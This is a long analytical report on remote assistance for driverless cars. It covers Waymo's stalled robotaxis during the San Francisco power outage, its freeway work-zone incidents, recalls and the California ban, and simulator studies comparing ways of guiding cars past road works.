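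The ADS normally resolves most requests before an assistant answers, which keeps the queue short. But during the power failure, cars waited at the dark signals for an answer. Each stopped car could also delay others, which might then send their own requests.

Smith suspects that robotaxi companies also manage their queues badly, which he thinks can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. An office that answers requests in order of arrival gives a car on an empty side street the same priority as one in front of a fire engine. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since introduced a form of triage for operational problems.

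At that hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on assistants in the Philippines during an emergency in San Francisco. Their distance probably added little to a wait of several minutes, and it meant their office still had electricity. Mahmood also demanded that Waymo be able to call in many more staff during an emergency, which would address the cause of the delay.

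### When stopping makes things worse

A car that stops at a dark junction is unlikely to hit anyone, which is the purpose of a minimal risk condition. But if the next two cars also stop there, nobody can get through.

One resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his home, and that the driver picking him up had to swerve between them. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, describes six cars blocking a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocking a road at Alamo Square.

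The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power failure. Waymo's lawyer had described the stops in front of emergency vehicles as few and "of short duration", based on an unfinished review of the company's records. The reported 40-minute delay is hard to reconcile with that description.

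The cars also blocked one another, which Smith considers a weakness in how companies help them. Two robotaxis might face each other in a narrow street, with a third behind the second. An assistant answering the first car's request might correctly say that the traffic light is out and the car may proceed, but it cannot move until the second car reverses, and the second cannot reverse until the third does. Three assistants could each give sensible advice about one car without clearing the street. Somebody has to see all three cars together and choose the order in which they move. Smith doubts that a system that treats every car as independent can easily do this.

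Tow trucks and recovery crews also have a harder time reaching the cars in a jam, because they have to use the same streets. Some of Waymo's own facilities had lost power too. Emergency workers got to some cars first but could not always get through to Waymo. City dispatchers called its hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Carroll said the city had become "a default roadside assistance" for the company.

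Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. He argues that if a car waits for help by pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 might describe it better than Level 4. A minimum standard would stop a company from counting every stationary car as a success for its fallback system, though it would not clear a blocked junction.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument beyond one city with eleven publicly reported incidents, sorted by whether the weakness lay in perception, planning or control. In one, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. Others include unplanned stops in front of buses and trams, and the Waymo car that blocked an ambulance after the Austin shooting. The paper concludes that stopping reduces the immediate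 risk of a collision but can shift danger and work onto other people.

Some of their cases are weaker evidence for that conclusion. In two, cars kept driving when they should have stopped, one through emergency scenes and the other away from police officers. They also say that a car caused more harm by stopping suddenly, which left a pedestrian pinned under a tyre. But according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the car, run by General Motors' former robotaxi company Cruise, stopped after the collision and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The further harm therefore came from moving again, so the case is evidence against a rule that a stopped car should always clear the lane quickly.

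Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and agencies report incidents inconsistently. The sample shows that stopping can go wrong in several ways, but not how often it does.

They propose that cars learn to take instructions from people at the scene. One system they review recognised a traffic controller's gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide, but this was in controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures. They also want cars to understand spoken instructions such as "pull over at the curb", and to check before acting that the instruction is safe and lawful and that the speaker has authority to give it.

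Cars that could take instructions from police and firefighters would have been useful in San Francisco, where police were directing traffic at some junctions. A firefighter could tell a car to pull over without calling the hotline, and the car would not have to wait for a remote assistant. The car would still need somewhere to pull over, and an impostor in a high-visibility jacket might also be able to direct it.

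### Whether remote driving would have cleared the streets

Tandon and colleagues also list remote driving as a possible remedy, and they describe expanding remote help to large fleets as an unsolved problem. A power failure would make that problem severe.

Suppose the 35 people in the earlier example had to drive each car through the junction and away from the obstruction, taking two minutes per car instead of 30 seconds. They could handle 17 or 18 cars a minute. With 100 requests arriving each minute, 825 would be waiting after ten minutes, and a new one would wait about 47 minutes. Using remote driving for every request would therefore have made the jam much worse.

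Remote driving could have helped with a few cars. If ten remote drivers had spent five minutes on each of the 63 cars that people later retrieved, they would have finished in just over half an hour. Some of those cars were parked out of the way, so moving only the urgent ones might have taken less time. The car in front of the ambulance would have been the obvious one to move first, provided that somebody had identified it and the network at that junction was good enough for remote driving.

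Elon Musk wrote that the power failure did not affect Tesla's robotaxis, Smart Cities Dive reported. Tesla's cars in San Francisco had human drivers on board, so their performance is not evidence that remote driving would have worked.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo has made two changes to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a power failure, which alerts its cars that signals there may be dark. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, as saying that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at those signals. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can act before a long queue forms.

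Sending the cars information about the power failure is probably better than hiring enough assistants to answer the same question hundreds of times. The assistants added little by confirming at each junction what the company could already have known about the whole area. But without their confirmation, the ADS loses a check on mistakes such as treating a working light as dead because a lorry hides it. The information about the power failure makes that mistake more likely to go unnoticed, particularly near the edge of the affected area or once power starts to return.

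The change also addresses only one shared cause. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display near the Presidio, and some lost battery power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) also reported that the cars blocked traffic. Knowing which traffic lights had power would not have kept the cars from getting stuck.

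Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed in December. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have problems.

He is mostly right, although the rule that made the cars send requests was part of the software. Waymo says it adopted that rule out of caution during its early deployment, and that it had worked in smaller power failures. But its success in small failures is poor evidence that it will work in a large one. In the invented example, 20 extra requests a minute would cause no lasting queue, because the assistants could still answer all 60 requests that arrived each minute. With 60 extra requests a minute, the queue would keep growing. Management has to work out the assistants' limit before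 a growing fleet reaches it.

Waymo says it did not stop sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. It had also relied on the electricity company's estimates of when power would return, which proved too optimistic. Neither reason required it to accept new bookings after 5 p.m. It could have refused them while the cars finished their trips.

### What regulators did next

In its January filing, Waymo argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the CPUC to address in its new rules. But Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should make companies keep backup remote staff for a catastrophic failure (carried in Insurance Journal as *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*). She and Koopman both said a company should need further permits once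 its fleet passes a certain size.

California's main response came from its DMV, whose April 2026 rules require companies to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. According to Digital Policy Alert, these emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

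The department published a first draft of these rules in August 2024, before the power failure, and the emergency provisions carry out a state law passed that year. The rules still address much of what went wrong in December, when a dispatcher could spend 53 minutes on hold. The order to leave an area may be harder to obey. A company can send the instruction within two minutes, but a car stuck between two others cannot follow it. If the instruction prompts hundreds of cars to ask for help, there will be another queue.

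The department can now limit a company's fleet size, hours or operating area. Previously, its only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke the permit. It could use these new limits to act on Koopman's and Cummings's concern about large fleets, although its published summary of the rules includes no minimum number of remote assistants and no test of how a company would handle a surge in requests.

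When companies report immobilised cars, they must also state whether several of their cars were stuck at the same time. The State Assembly's briefing defines an immobilisation as a stop in a live lane after which someone must retrieve the car or drive it. Under that definition, a car that blocked a junction for ten minutes and drove on after a late answer would not count. The reports would have left out more than 96% of the long stops on 20 December, though the CPUC's separate count of stops over two minutes would still include them.

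## Waymo cars in closed freeway work zones

In San Francisco, Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights and sent more requests than the assistants could answer. On freeways in Arizona and California in 2026, by contrast, Waymo cars drove into closed ramps or lanes more than twenty times, and no public account shows that any of them sent a request for help beforehand.

### The entries, the recalls and the ban

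Waymo opened its freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025 and added Miami and Austin during 2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The problem with work zones, which are stretches of road that crews have closed or altered for construction or maintenance, became known in April 2026. The dates up to June in this table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June and amended in July.

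| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car in Phoenix passes ramp closure signs and enters a work zone |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway operations |
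| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 |
| 9 November | Three cars drive into a coned-off work zone |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 cars |

Waymo had also restricted freeway driving in April, after the Phoenix entries, until its cars had better information about closures and responded to it better. Less than a month later, the seven cars in the Bay Area entered a work zone differently, through the cones beside an open lane.

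Freeway service for passengers seems not to have returned until late July. Holt (2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*) reported the return on 29 July. A day later, Barmann (2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*) expected the cars back on Bay Area freeways within days. The operations Waymo resumed on 25 June may have been in other cities or without paying passengers.

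The sources do not fully agree on the date of the Burlingame entries. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) gives the California DMV's date as 5 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Those last three may be separate incidents or the Burlingame entries under a different date. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, placed the Burlingame entries in the previous week, which fits 9 November better.

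Three Waymo cars entered a work zone on 9 November, after the company had tried to prevent it. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper article based partly on the recall filing, says that on 6 November Waymo restricted where its cars could drive to keep them out of closed lanes, then added more restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

The 11 November ban applies to both of Waymo's California permits, one for its public service and one for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It appears to be an early use of the DMV's new power to limit where a company operates without taking away its permit. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day but still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

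Both the ban and the wider pause were still in force on 30 November, when Rivers reported that Waymo had not finished a remedy. A week earlier, in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins of The Verge had said that Waymo had already sent out a software update for these problems. He may have meant another recall that Waymo filed on the same day, over police directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times reported that Waymo finished that update on 6 November but was still working on the one for closed lanes.

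### The defect and the June remedy

In the June recall, Waymo described the defect as a car entering a freeway work zone and driving through it at speed. It said this could happen because the ADS failed to recognise the work zone, because it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. Waymo blamed a failure of recognition in Phoenix and said that one or both causes had contributed in the Bay Area.

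Planning software commonly gives each possible path a penalty and picks the path with the lowest. Waymo has not published its penalties, so the numbers here are invented. If a lorry ahead brakes hard, staying in the lane behind it might carry a penalty of 10, and crossing a line of cones into the empty closed lane alongside a penalty of 6, so the car would cross the cones. If Waymo raised the penalty for entering a closed lane to 20, the car would stay in its lane and brake.

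The higher penalty helps only if the ADS recognises the closure. If it estimates a 30% chance that the lane is closed and scales the penalty accordingly, the penalty for crossing the cones is 6 again and the car makes the same mistake. Waymo therefore had to improve both how the ADS recognises closures and how it prioritises avoiding them, and NHTSA's amended recall report lists changes to both. The new software also slows the car when it detects that it may be in a work zone, and responds better to emergency vehicles there.

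Waymo also made two changes outside the software. One was to better identify planned work zones so that cars are less likely to enter them. The other was to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" after a car has entered one. Waymo does not explain the second change, which could mean an automatic alert to staff, extra tools for suggesting a way out, or both.

The eleven incidents in October and November came after these changes, so the remedy was inadequate. The changes may still have made some difference, but the incidents can't settle this because Waymo added freeway service in Austin in September and has not published how many closures its cars met before and after the recall. The second recall covers more cars than the first, including those with Waymo's newer sixth-generation system, and its interim remedy is to keep them all off freeways.

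### Why a work zone is hard to recognise

Waymo's cars rely on detailed maps as well as cameras, radar and laser scanners. On an ordinary freeway, the lanes on the map match what the sensors detect. In a work zone, the map still shows the closed lane as open, and often the painted lines do too. Only the temporary signs, cones and vehicles indicate the closure, so the automated driving system has to give them more weight than the map and painted lines it normally relies on.

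People read a row of cones as a line because they know what cones are for, but a collision check treats each cone as a separate obstacle with a gap beside it. If the cones are 20 metres apart, a five-metre car can pass between them without touching either. The closed lane may also be the emptiest on the freeway, so software trying to avoid a hazard in the next lane may favour it.

Crews often close lanes at night and reopen them before the morning traffic, so a map that was right in the afternoon can be wrong by ten in the evening. Crews may also move the cones during the night as the work moves along the road, so a route that one car drove safely at midnight may be closed to another at two.

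Workers on foot are in the greatest danger. They may have their backs to the traffic or step out from behind a lorry, because they expect the cones to keep cars away. Even if it reacts instantly, a car braking hard on a dry road needs about 60 metres to stop from 65 mph, compared with about 9 metres from 25 mph. At 65 mph, an ADS that detects pedestrians well could still be unable to stop for a worker who appears 40 metres ahead.

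A police traffic break closes the road without any cones. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, explains that one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic while crews ahead remove debris or clear a crash. His first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down because a police car was swerving in front of him. The Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get past the traffic break it met. Rivers says it briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it there, and Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

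An ADS could pass a patrol car that is moving slowly from side to side just because it classifies it as a slow vehicle with open road ahead. The ADS could identify every object in the scene correctly and still do the wrong thing if it didn't account for why the patrol car was moving that way. Waymo has not said whether this is what happened.

The recall over hand signals involved a similar mistake. Tiền Phong describes a car that stopped correctly in May for a police officer directing traffic at a junction. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the way ahead looked clear, the car moved off without a new signal and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. The ADS had recognised the instruction but stopped following it once the officer was out of view. Little would have prompted it to request help, since the junction looked clear by then.

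### "Imminent hazard"

Elliot Slade and his fiancée rode in a Waymo through a freeway work zone in May. He told CBS News that they saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up. He thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway by itself and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

In a post that Barmann reproduced, Slade wrote that the car had "blasted through cones", swerved around large trucks and sped away from the police, and that he had "felt utterly helpless". According to Waymo's report, the Bay Area cars drove between cones, and a passenger in a swerving car would have difficulty telling whether it touched one. His account of the speed fits the defect Waymo described. Waymo offered three free rides to a passenger who had feared for his life, according to *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction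 zones* (Popa, 2026).

When California imposed the ban, DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered active work zones with workers, vehicles and equipment present. He noted that the November entries had come after earlier restrictions and corrective measures.

Waymo replied that its cars' recent encounters with work zones on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions and were "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that the 13 entries into work zones in April and May also caused no injuries. Together with the eleven in the autumn, that makes 24 incidents without an injury.

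Twenty-four entries without an injury are too few to establish that such entries are safe. Even if one entry in ten injured somebody, there would be about an 8% chance of 24 in a row without an injury. The evidence is weaker still if several cars drove through the same site on the same night, because they may all have benefited from the same luck, such as a crew working at the far end.

Calling the incidents isolated is harder to defend. Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week, so 11 incidents in 40 days is roughly one per 260,000 trips. Most trips never come near a closed freeway lane, so that rate understates how often a Waymo car that meets a closure drives into it, a figure Waymo has not published. Twelve of the 13 incidents in the spring also happened on two days, as one would expect when every car runs the same software and makes the same mistake at the same kind of site.

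### Whether the cars asked for help

Waymo's recall report for the spring does not state whether any of the 13 cars sent a request, whether staff noticed an entry as it happened, or whether anyone intervened. The published accounts of the Burlingame cars, the traffic break and the 9 November entries omit the same details. In his account to CBS News, Slade did not mention anyone from Waymo contacting him during the drive.

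Waymo learned of the entries quickly. Its Field Safety Committee, the internal group that reviews such events, met the day after the five in Phoenix and again the day after the seven in the Bay Area. But Waymo could have learned of them from police, passengers or the cars' own records, so the quick reviews do not prove that a remote assistant was watching at the time.

A remote assistant connected early enough could have used the tools Waymo describes to help in each case. In Phoenix she could have confirmed that the ramp was closed, and in the Bay Area and near Burlingame she could have marked the lanes beyond the cones as closed. On Interstate 280 she could have told the ADS to stay in its lane behind the police. Most people could give these answers after looking at the video for a few seconds.

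In many cases, remote assistants probably had no chance to help, because they join only when the ADS sends a request. An ADS that fails to recognise a work zone may treat an empty lane as unambiguous and send no request. Koopman described this danger of a car failing to detect that it is confused.

Hawkins said that one car rolled straight into a work site without braking, which supports this explanation because a car would be expected to do that if its ADS had detected nothing unusual. The car's speed is not conclusive, though, because Waymo added the rule that slows a car in a suspected work zone only in June. A car in April might have detected something odd, sent a request and continued at full speed while it waited.

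At 65 mph a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds, so the correct answer to a request sent at the first cone could arrive after the car had entered the closed lane. Help could also come too late if the ADS did recognise the cones but crossed them to avoid something else. It would have selected that path within a second or so, and any request would have been about how to get out of the lane.

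Hawkins thinks latency is part of Waymo's difficulty on freeways, because remote staff have to respond faster when the car is doing 70 mph. But most of the delay is the time staff take to think, and even an instant connection would make no difference if the automated driving system sends no request.

Remote driving would fail for the same reason. A remote driver might help after the car had stopped among the cones, but by then the car would already have driven the most dangerous part of the route.

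Other people could alert Waymo. A passenger, if there is one, can contact Waymo's staff but may not know to do so. A police officer can scan the code on the side of a stationary car, as one did in Austin, but cannot scan it while chasing the car along a freeway.

### Detection, closure data, monitoring and a stop command

Better detection is the best remedy where it works, because it acts before the car reaches the cones and needs no connection. It also makes remote assistance more useful. Suppose the ADS sends a request when it estimates the chance of a work zone at more than 50%. A car that estimates 30% drives on without sending one. If Waymo lowered the threshold to 10%, that car would slow down and send a request. At 25 mph, it would travel only 56 metres during a five-second wait.

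A lower threshold would lead to more needless requests, and a car that brakes on an open freeway for an imaginary work zone could be hit from behind. It also wouldn't help when a car estimates the chance of a work zone at close to zero, which may have happened in Phoenix, where the cars drove past the closure signs. Eleven more incidents occurred in the autumn after two rounds of changes in the spring, so relying on detection alone would be unwise.

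Closure data can compensate for some of those failures because it does not depend on the car's sensors. Waymo described the Phoenix work zones as "pre-planned", so a fleet with data on them could have avoided the ramps whatever the signs looked like. The car should treat a lane as closed if either the data or the sensors indicate that it is, because a missed closure could kill a worker, while a false report would only cause a detour.

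The data has to be detailed enough, however. A notice of overnight roadworks on a freeway does not identify which lane is closed at a given moment, and crews may start early or move the cones. The safest response to such a notice would be to keep cars off the whole stretch until morning. No schedule would have included the traffic break on Interstate 280, because police create these breaks when they need them. Waymo's June remedy already included better identification of planned work zones, and the company has not explained why that failed to prevent the autumn entries.

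Continuous monitoring would let a person notice a mistake that the ADS had missed, but the work would be extremely dull. Suppose 140 Waymo cars were on freeways at any time, about a tenth of the cars moving in an average hour in February. They would have driven for about 134,000 hours in the 40 days to 9 November, a period with eleven closed-lane incidents. At that rate, a person who watched one car full time would see an incident about once every six years. Few people could stay alert for that long, and those who did would still need a second or two to recognise the mistake.

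Software in Waymo's office could do the same job without the lapses in attention that boredom causes. It could compare each car's position with the list of closures and alert an assistant if a car entered one. It could also alert an assistant if a passenger called or a police car appeared close behind with its lights on. The alert would replace the request that the ADS had failed to send, and it could be used to warn the cars behind. If the seven cars in the Bay Area arrived one after another, a warning after the first entered might have kept out the other six. Waymo's report doesn't give the times or exact places, so it is unclear how many entries this would have prevented.

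Advice may not be enough for an assistant to act on such an alert if the ADS still treats the lane as open. A remote stop command would be more reliable, and it is much simpler than remote driving. German law already requires such a command for driverless cars, but outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo's assistants have one.

The command would usually come too late to keep a car out of a work zone, but it could shorten the drive through one. A car doing 65 mph takes 69 seconds to cover a two-kilometre closure. If an assistant sent the command 15 seconds after the car entered, it would stop after about 500 metres, which would help workers in the remaining 1,500 metres but not those near the entrance.

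Stopping can also be dangerous, because a car that stops in the open lane next to the cones could be hit at freeway speed. A car that stops in a closed lane is fairly safe from traffic but may block the crew's lorries. The command should therefore make the car slow down immediately and let the ADS choose where to stop, with the assistant's advice if there is time. An intruder could use the command to halt many cars at once, so it would need strict limits on who could send it and to how many cars. Once the car has stopped, an assistant has time to help it out, and researchers have compared several ways of guiding a car past road works.

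## A test of ways to guide a car past road works

When a car stops at a row of cones and asks for help, a remote assistant can respond in several ways, from approving the car's plan to drawing a route on a screen. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) used their simulator, ROADS, to compare three forms of guidance that other researchers had proposed. They tested which form was easiest for the assistant and how well each worked when several cars asked for help at once.

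### From approving a plan to drawing a path

An assistant has the least choice when she can only accept or reject a single manoeuvre that the ADS proposes. The ADS keeps checking for obstacles as it drives. Motional's cars can work this way. *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) presents a tablet interface that gives the assistant slightly more choice. She picks a command such as "Bypass from Left", and the ADS works out the steering and speed. The tablet displays only commands that suit the reason the car stopped, so Tener and Lanir have to assume that the ADS can usually identify that reason. This is reasonable when a fallen branch blocks the road, but less so when the ADS cannot interpret a row of cones.

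The next step up is choosing among several paths. Majstorović and Diermeyer (2023), in *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles*, proposed a detailed version. An ADS normally rejects any route outside its operational design domain. When the car is stuck, their software searches again with looser limits, so that a route may cross a parking area, a pavement or a solid line. It sends the assistant up to three paths, labels each with the limits it would break, and recommends the one with the lowest cost. For each segment of road, the cost is:

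cost = w₁ × distance + w₂ ÷ preference

The preference is a number engineers assign to each kind of exception, and the two weights determine how long a detour the software will accept to avoid a less preferred exception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that w₁ is 1 per metre, w₂ is 100, and the preference is 5 for a parking area and 1 for a solid line. A path then gets a penalty of 20 for using the parking area or 100 for crossing the line. The software would recommend the parking area unless that route was more than 80 metres longer.

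In their simulations, Majstorović and Diermeyer ranked crossing a solid line as the least preferred exception, below even driving on the pavement. Most drivers would rather cross a line into an empty lane than drive where people walk. This mismatch is a good reason to have a person choose, and the assistant can overrule the recommendation. The assistant is responsible for the decision to break a limit, while the ADS remains responsible for driving safely and can stop and ask again at any point. Majstorović and Diermeyer tested the idea only in simulation, on fairly simple scenes.

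With waypoint guidance, the assistant creates the path herself by clicking points on a map or camera image. In their 2022 survey, Majstorović and colleagues explain that the ADS fits a path to the points but still plans its own movement along it, so it can deviate when its sensors detect an obstacle. One drawback is that the car may stop and start.

Engineers use "trajectory" to mean a path together with the speed at each point along it, and the survey counts guidance of this kind as remote driving. Colley and colleagues use the term for a more limited method, in which the assistant draws a path with the mouse while the ADS controls the speed and avoids collisions. This is remote assistance, so their results do not apply directly to guidance that also sets the car's speed.

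Correcting the car's perception is hard to place on this scale because the assistant plans no route. In the method the survey describes, she draws a shape around something the ADS has detected, such as a cloud of steam, and marks the area as free. The ADS then plans the path and speed itself and still checks for obstacles elsewhere. It could ignore a real hazard inside the marked area, such as a person walking in, unless its software limits the correction to the original object.

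### Cones in the right lane

Suppose a street has one lane in each direction. The car is in the right-hand lane, which cones close for 40 metres. The only open path crosses a solid painted line into the oncoming lane. The car has stopped and sent a request.

If the assistant chooses from the car's proposals, she receives one path with a label warning that it crosses a solid line. Before accepting it, she has to check that the cones leave the other lane open and that nobody is holding back traffic with a stop sign. The ADS, not the assistant, chooses the speed, the distance from the cones and the moment to set off, and it waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic.

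After the assistant sends her answer, a worker steps out from between the cones. The ADS should still brake, because the assistant only gave it permission to cross a line. At 10 mph, with half a second to react and hard braking on a dry road, the car would stop in less than four metres. It might stop in the oncoming lane, and if the worker stayed in the way, the ADS would have to find another way past or send a new request.

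A remote operator has much more to specify when giving the car a full trajectory. In the example with the cones, she would have to decide where to leave the lane, how much room to give the cones and where to return. Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer (2024), in *Trajectory Guidance*, tested this method on a real car at a mock construction site in Germany. Their operator clicked six or seven points to cover about 60 metres and could set a maximum speed. Software joined the points into a smooth curve and calculated the speed along it. The car checked that it could follow the trajectory safely, and the operator then looked at the scene again before approving the trajectory.

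She would also have to keep watching, because in this system the operator is responsible for safety and must press an emergency stop if the worker steps out. The design calls for the car to stop by itself if it detects a risk of collision, but Majstorovic and colleagues left a dedicated collision-avoidance module for later work. If the operator were the only protection, and her reaction time and the two-way latency totalled 1.5 seconds, a car moving at 5 km/h would travel about two metres before the brakes responded. At 36 km/h, the highest speed available to her, it would travel 15 metres. The operator on the test track rarely went faster than 5 km/h.

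### What the participants in ROADS had to do

Colley and colleagues recruited 23 people aged 18 to 28, none of whom had experience of remote operation. On average they played video games for about 13 hours a week. Each participant sat at a single monitor with a mouse and keyboard and viewed a simulated three-lane motorway from above, with road works on the left or right.

Each car was travelling at about 120 km/h when it sent its request. It needed guidance for 600 metres but already had a path for the first 200, which it would cover in six seconds at that speed. If the participant added nothing, the car eventually stopped and held up the traffic behind it.

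Participants guided cars by choosing a path, placing waypoints or drawing a path. When choosing, they had up to three coloured paths, or two within the road works. They used each method with one, two, three and four simultaneous requests, so each participant completed 12 trials and handled 30 requests. They had 120 seconds to deal with all the cars in a trial.

The researchers recorded missed requests, how long stopped cars waited for attention, and how far the cars strayed from the centre of a lane. After each trial, participants rated their workload and the system. At the end they ranked the three forms of guidance.

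| Average result | Choosing a path | Placing waypoints | Drawing a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, on a 20-point scale (lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability, out of 100 (higher is better) | 82 | 65 | 58 |
| Deviation from lane centre, summed along the route (lower is better) | 96 | 132 | 130 |
| Satisfaction score (lower is better) | −1.20 | −0.52 | −0.01 |

Choosing a path did best on every measure in the table and also left stopped cars waiting for the shortest time. Participants ranked it first, waypoints second and drawing last. They missed the most requests when drawing, and the gap between drawing and the other methods grew sharply when four cars needed help at the same time.

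Much of this difference probably comes from the number of inputs each method needs. At the simulator's standard zoom, a participant needed at least three inputs to get a car through by choosing paths, seven by placing waypoints and ten by drawing. When four cars are waiting, the minimum is 12 inputs by choosing paths and 40 by drawing.

A lower satisfaction score means a more satisfied participant. The paper's abstract reports "lower satisfaction" for choosing a path, but participants found it the most satisfying. The same confusion seems to affect the paper's conclusion that people were most satisfied with two requests at a time. The average score was −0.86 with one request and 0.47 with two, which is worse. The second figure may be missing a minus sign, since it fits poorly with the other averages, but −0.47 would still be worse than −0.86. Workload also rose from 5.5 with one car to 7.8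 with two. People could cope with two cars at once, but these scores are no evidence that they preferred it.

### How far the results apply to real road works

Colley and colleagues left out latency and tested only one kind of scene. Each session lasted about 80 minutes, so the results cannot show how a tired assistant would perform near the end of a shift.

A larger gap is that the simulator always offered at least one suitable path, so participants never had to notice that every proposal was wrong. At real road works, the ADS may need help because it has misread the cones, and its proposals may then depend on the same mistake. An assistant who has accepted many good paths in a row may not look closely at the next one. Colley and colleagues recognise that a real system will sometimes propose poor paths, and they recommend using waypoints when it does.

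The simulated cars also handled collision avoidance. A badly drawn path could therefore delay a car or take it out of its lane, but the experiment did not measure how often such a path would endanger a worker.

The participants' lack of professional training probably affects how many cars each person could handle more than the order of the three methods. One participant suggested that the car should be able to reverse, which a trained assistant would have known it could already do. Training might also narrow the gap between drawing a path and choosing one, because there is more to learn about drawing a good path. But these participants were young and used to video games, so older recruits might find the mouse harder to use. Colley and colleagues describe their results as a best case.

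### Tests with other equipment

Nick, Käppler and Deml, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, got a different ranking in *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, where participants used a pen instead of a mouse. They showed 18 people videos of six real driving scenes, some with road construction. Participants answered each request by labelling an obstacle, drawing a path around it or tapping waypoints on a touch screen. Labelling took 28 seconds on average, drawing 34 and waypoints 36, but with so few people these differences could easily be due to chance. Labelling produced the lowest workload.

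Participants liked waypoints least, whereas those in ROADS liked drawing least. The equipment and the task could explain the difference. Drawing is easier with a pen than with a mouse, and going round a single obstacle may take just one stroke, while the ROADS participants had to keep extending a path for hundreds of metres.

A newer study also casts some doubt on how much better it is to choose a path than to draw one. In *Designing Remote Assistance Interfaces for Automated Vehicles* (Nick, Lamesic and Deml, 2026), 35 people chose manoeuvres that the system suggested and drew their own paths. The study found no statistically significant difference in usability or user experience. The methods may still differ, but a difference as large as the one in ROADS would probably have shown up. Their poster on the study, *When an automated vehicle gets stuck*, recommends combining the methods, with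 drawing for cases that need more freedom over where the car goes.

These experiments compared forms of guidance with each other, but not with remote steering. Majstorovic and colleagues compared guidance with remote steering on their test track. One experienced operator got the car past the construction site seven times with a steering wheel and pedals, then seven times by planning trajectories. Runs took 56.7 seconds on average with steering and 72.6 seconds with trajectories, including 21.4 seconds of planning. Once the car was moving, it finished slightly sooner with a trajectory, even though it kept further from the obstacles. The operator always steered first, so practice may have helped with the later runs. With one operator and 14 runs, the test shows that planning trajectories works but is only weak evidence about which method is faster.

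### When guidance is enough

In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) asked eight specialists to rank six methods after watching simulated scenes. When the car had to cross a solid line to pass a parked vehicle blocking its lane, choosing a path and correcting the car's perception tied for first, above every form of remote driving.

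The specialists ranked the methods differently for a construction site that was missing from the car's map, where cones marked the new lanes. Their first choice was a form of remote driving in which the car can override the driver to avoid a collision. Waypoints came second and choosing a path third. Correcting perception came last, and one specialist thought it could not solve the problem. It would not help if the ADS had already detected every cone correctly but still could not work out where the lane went.

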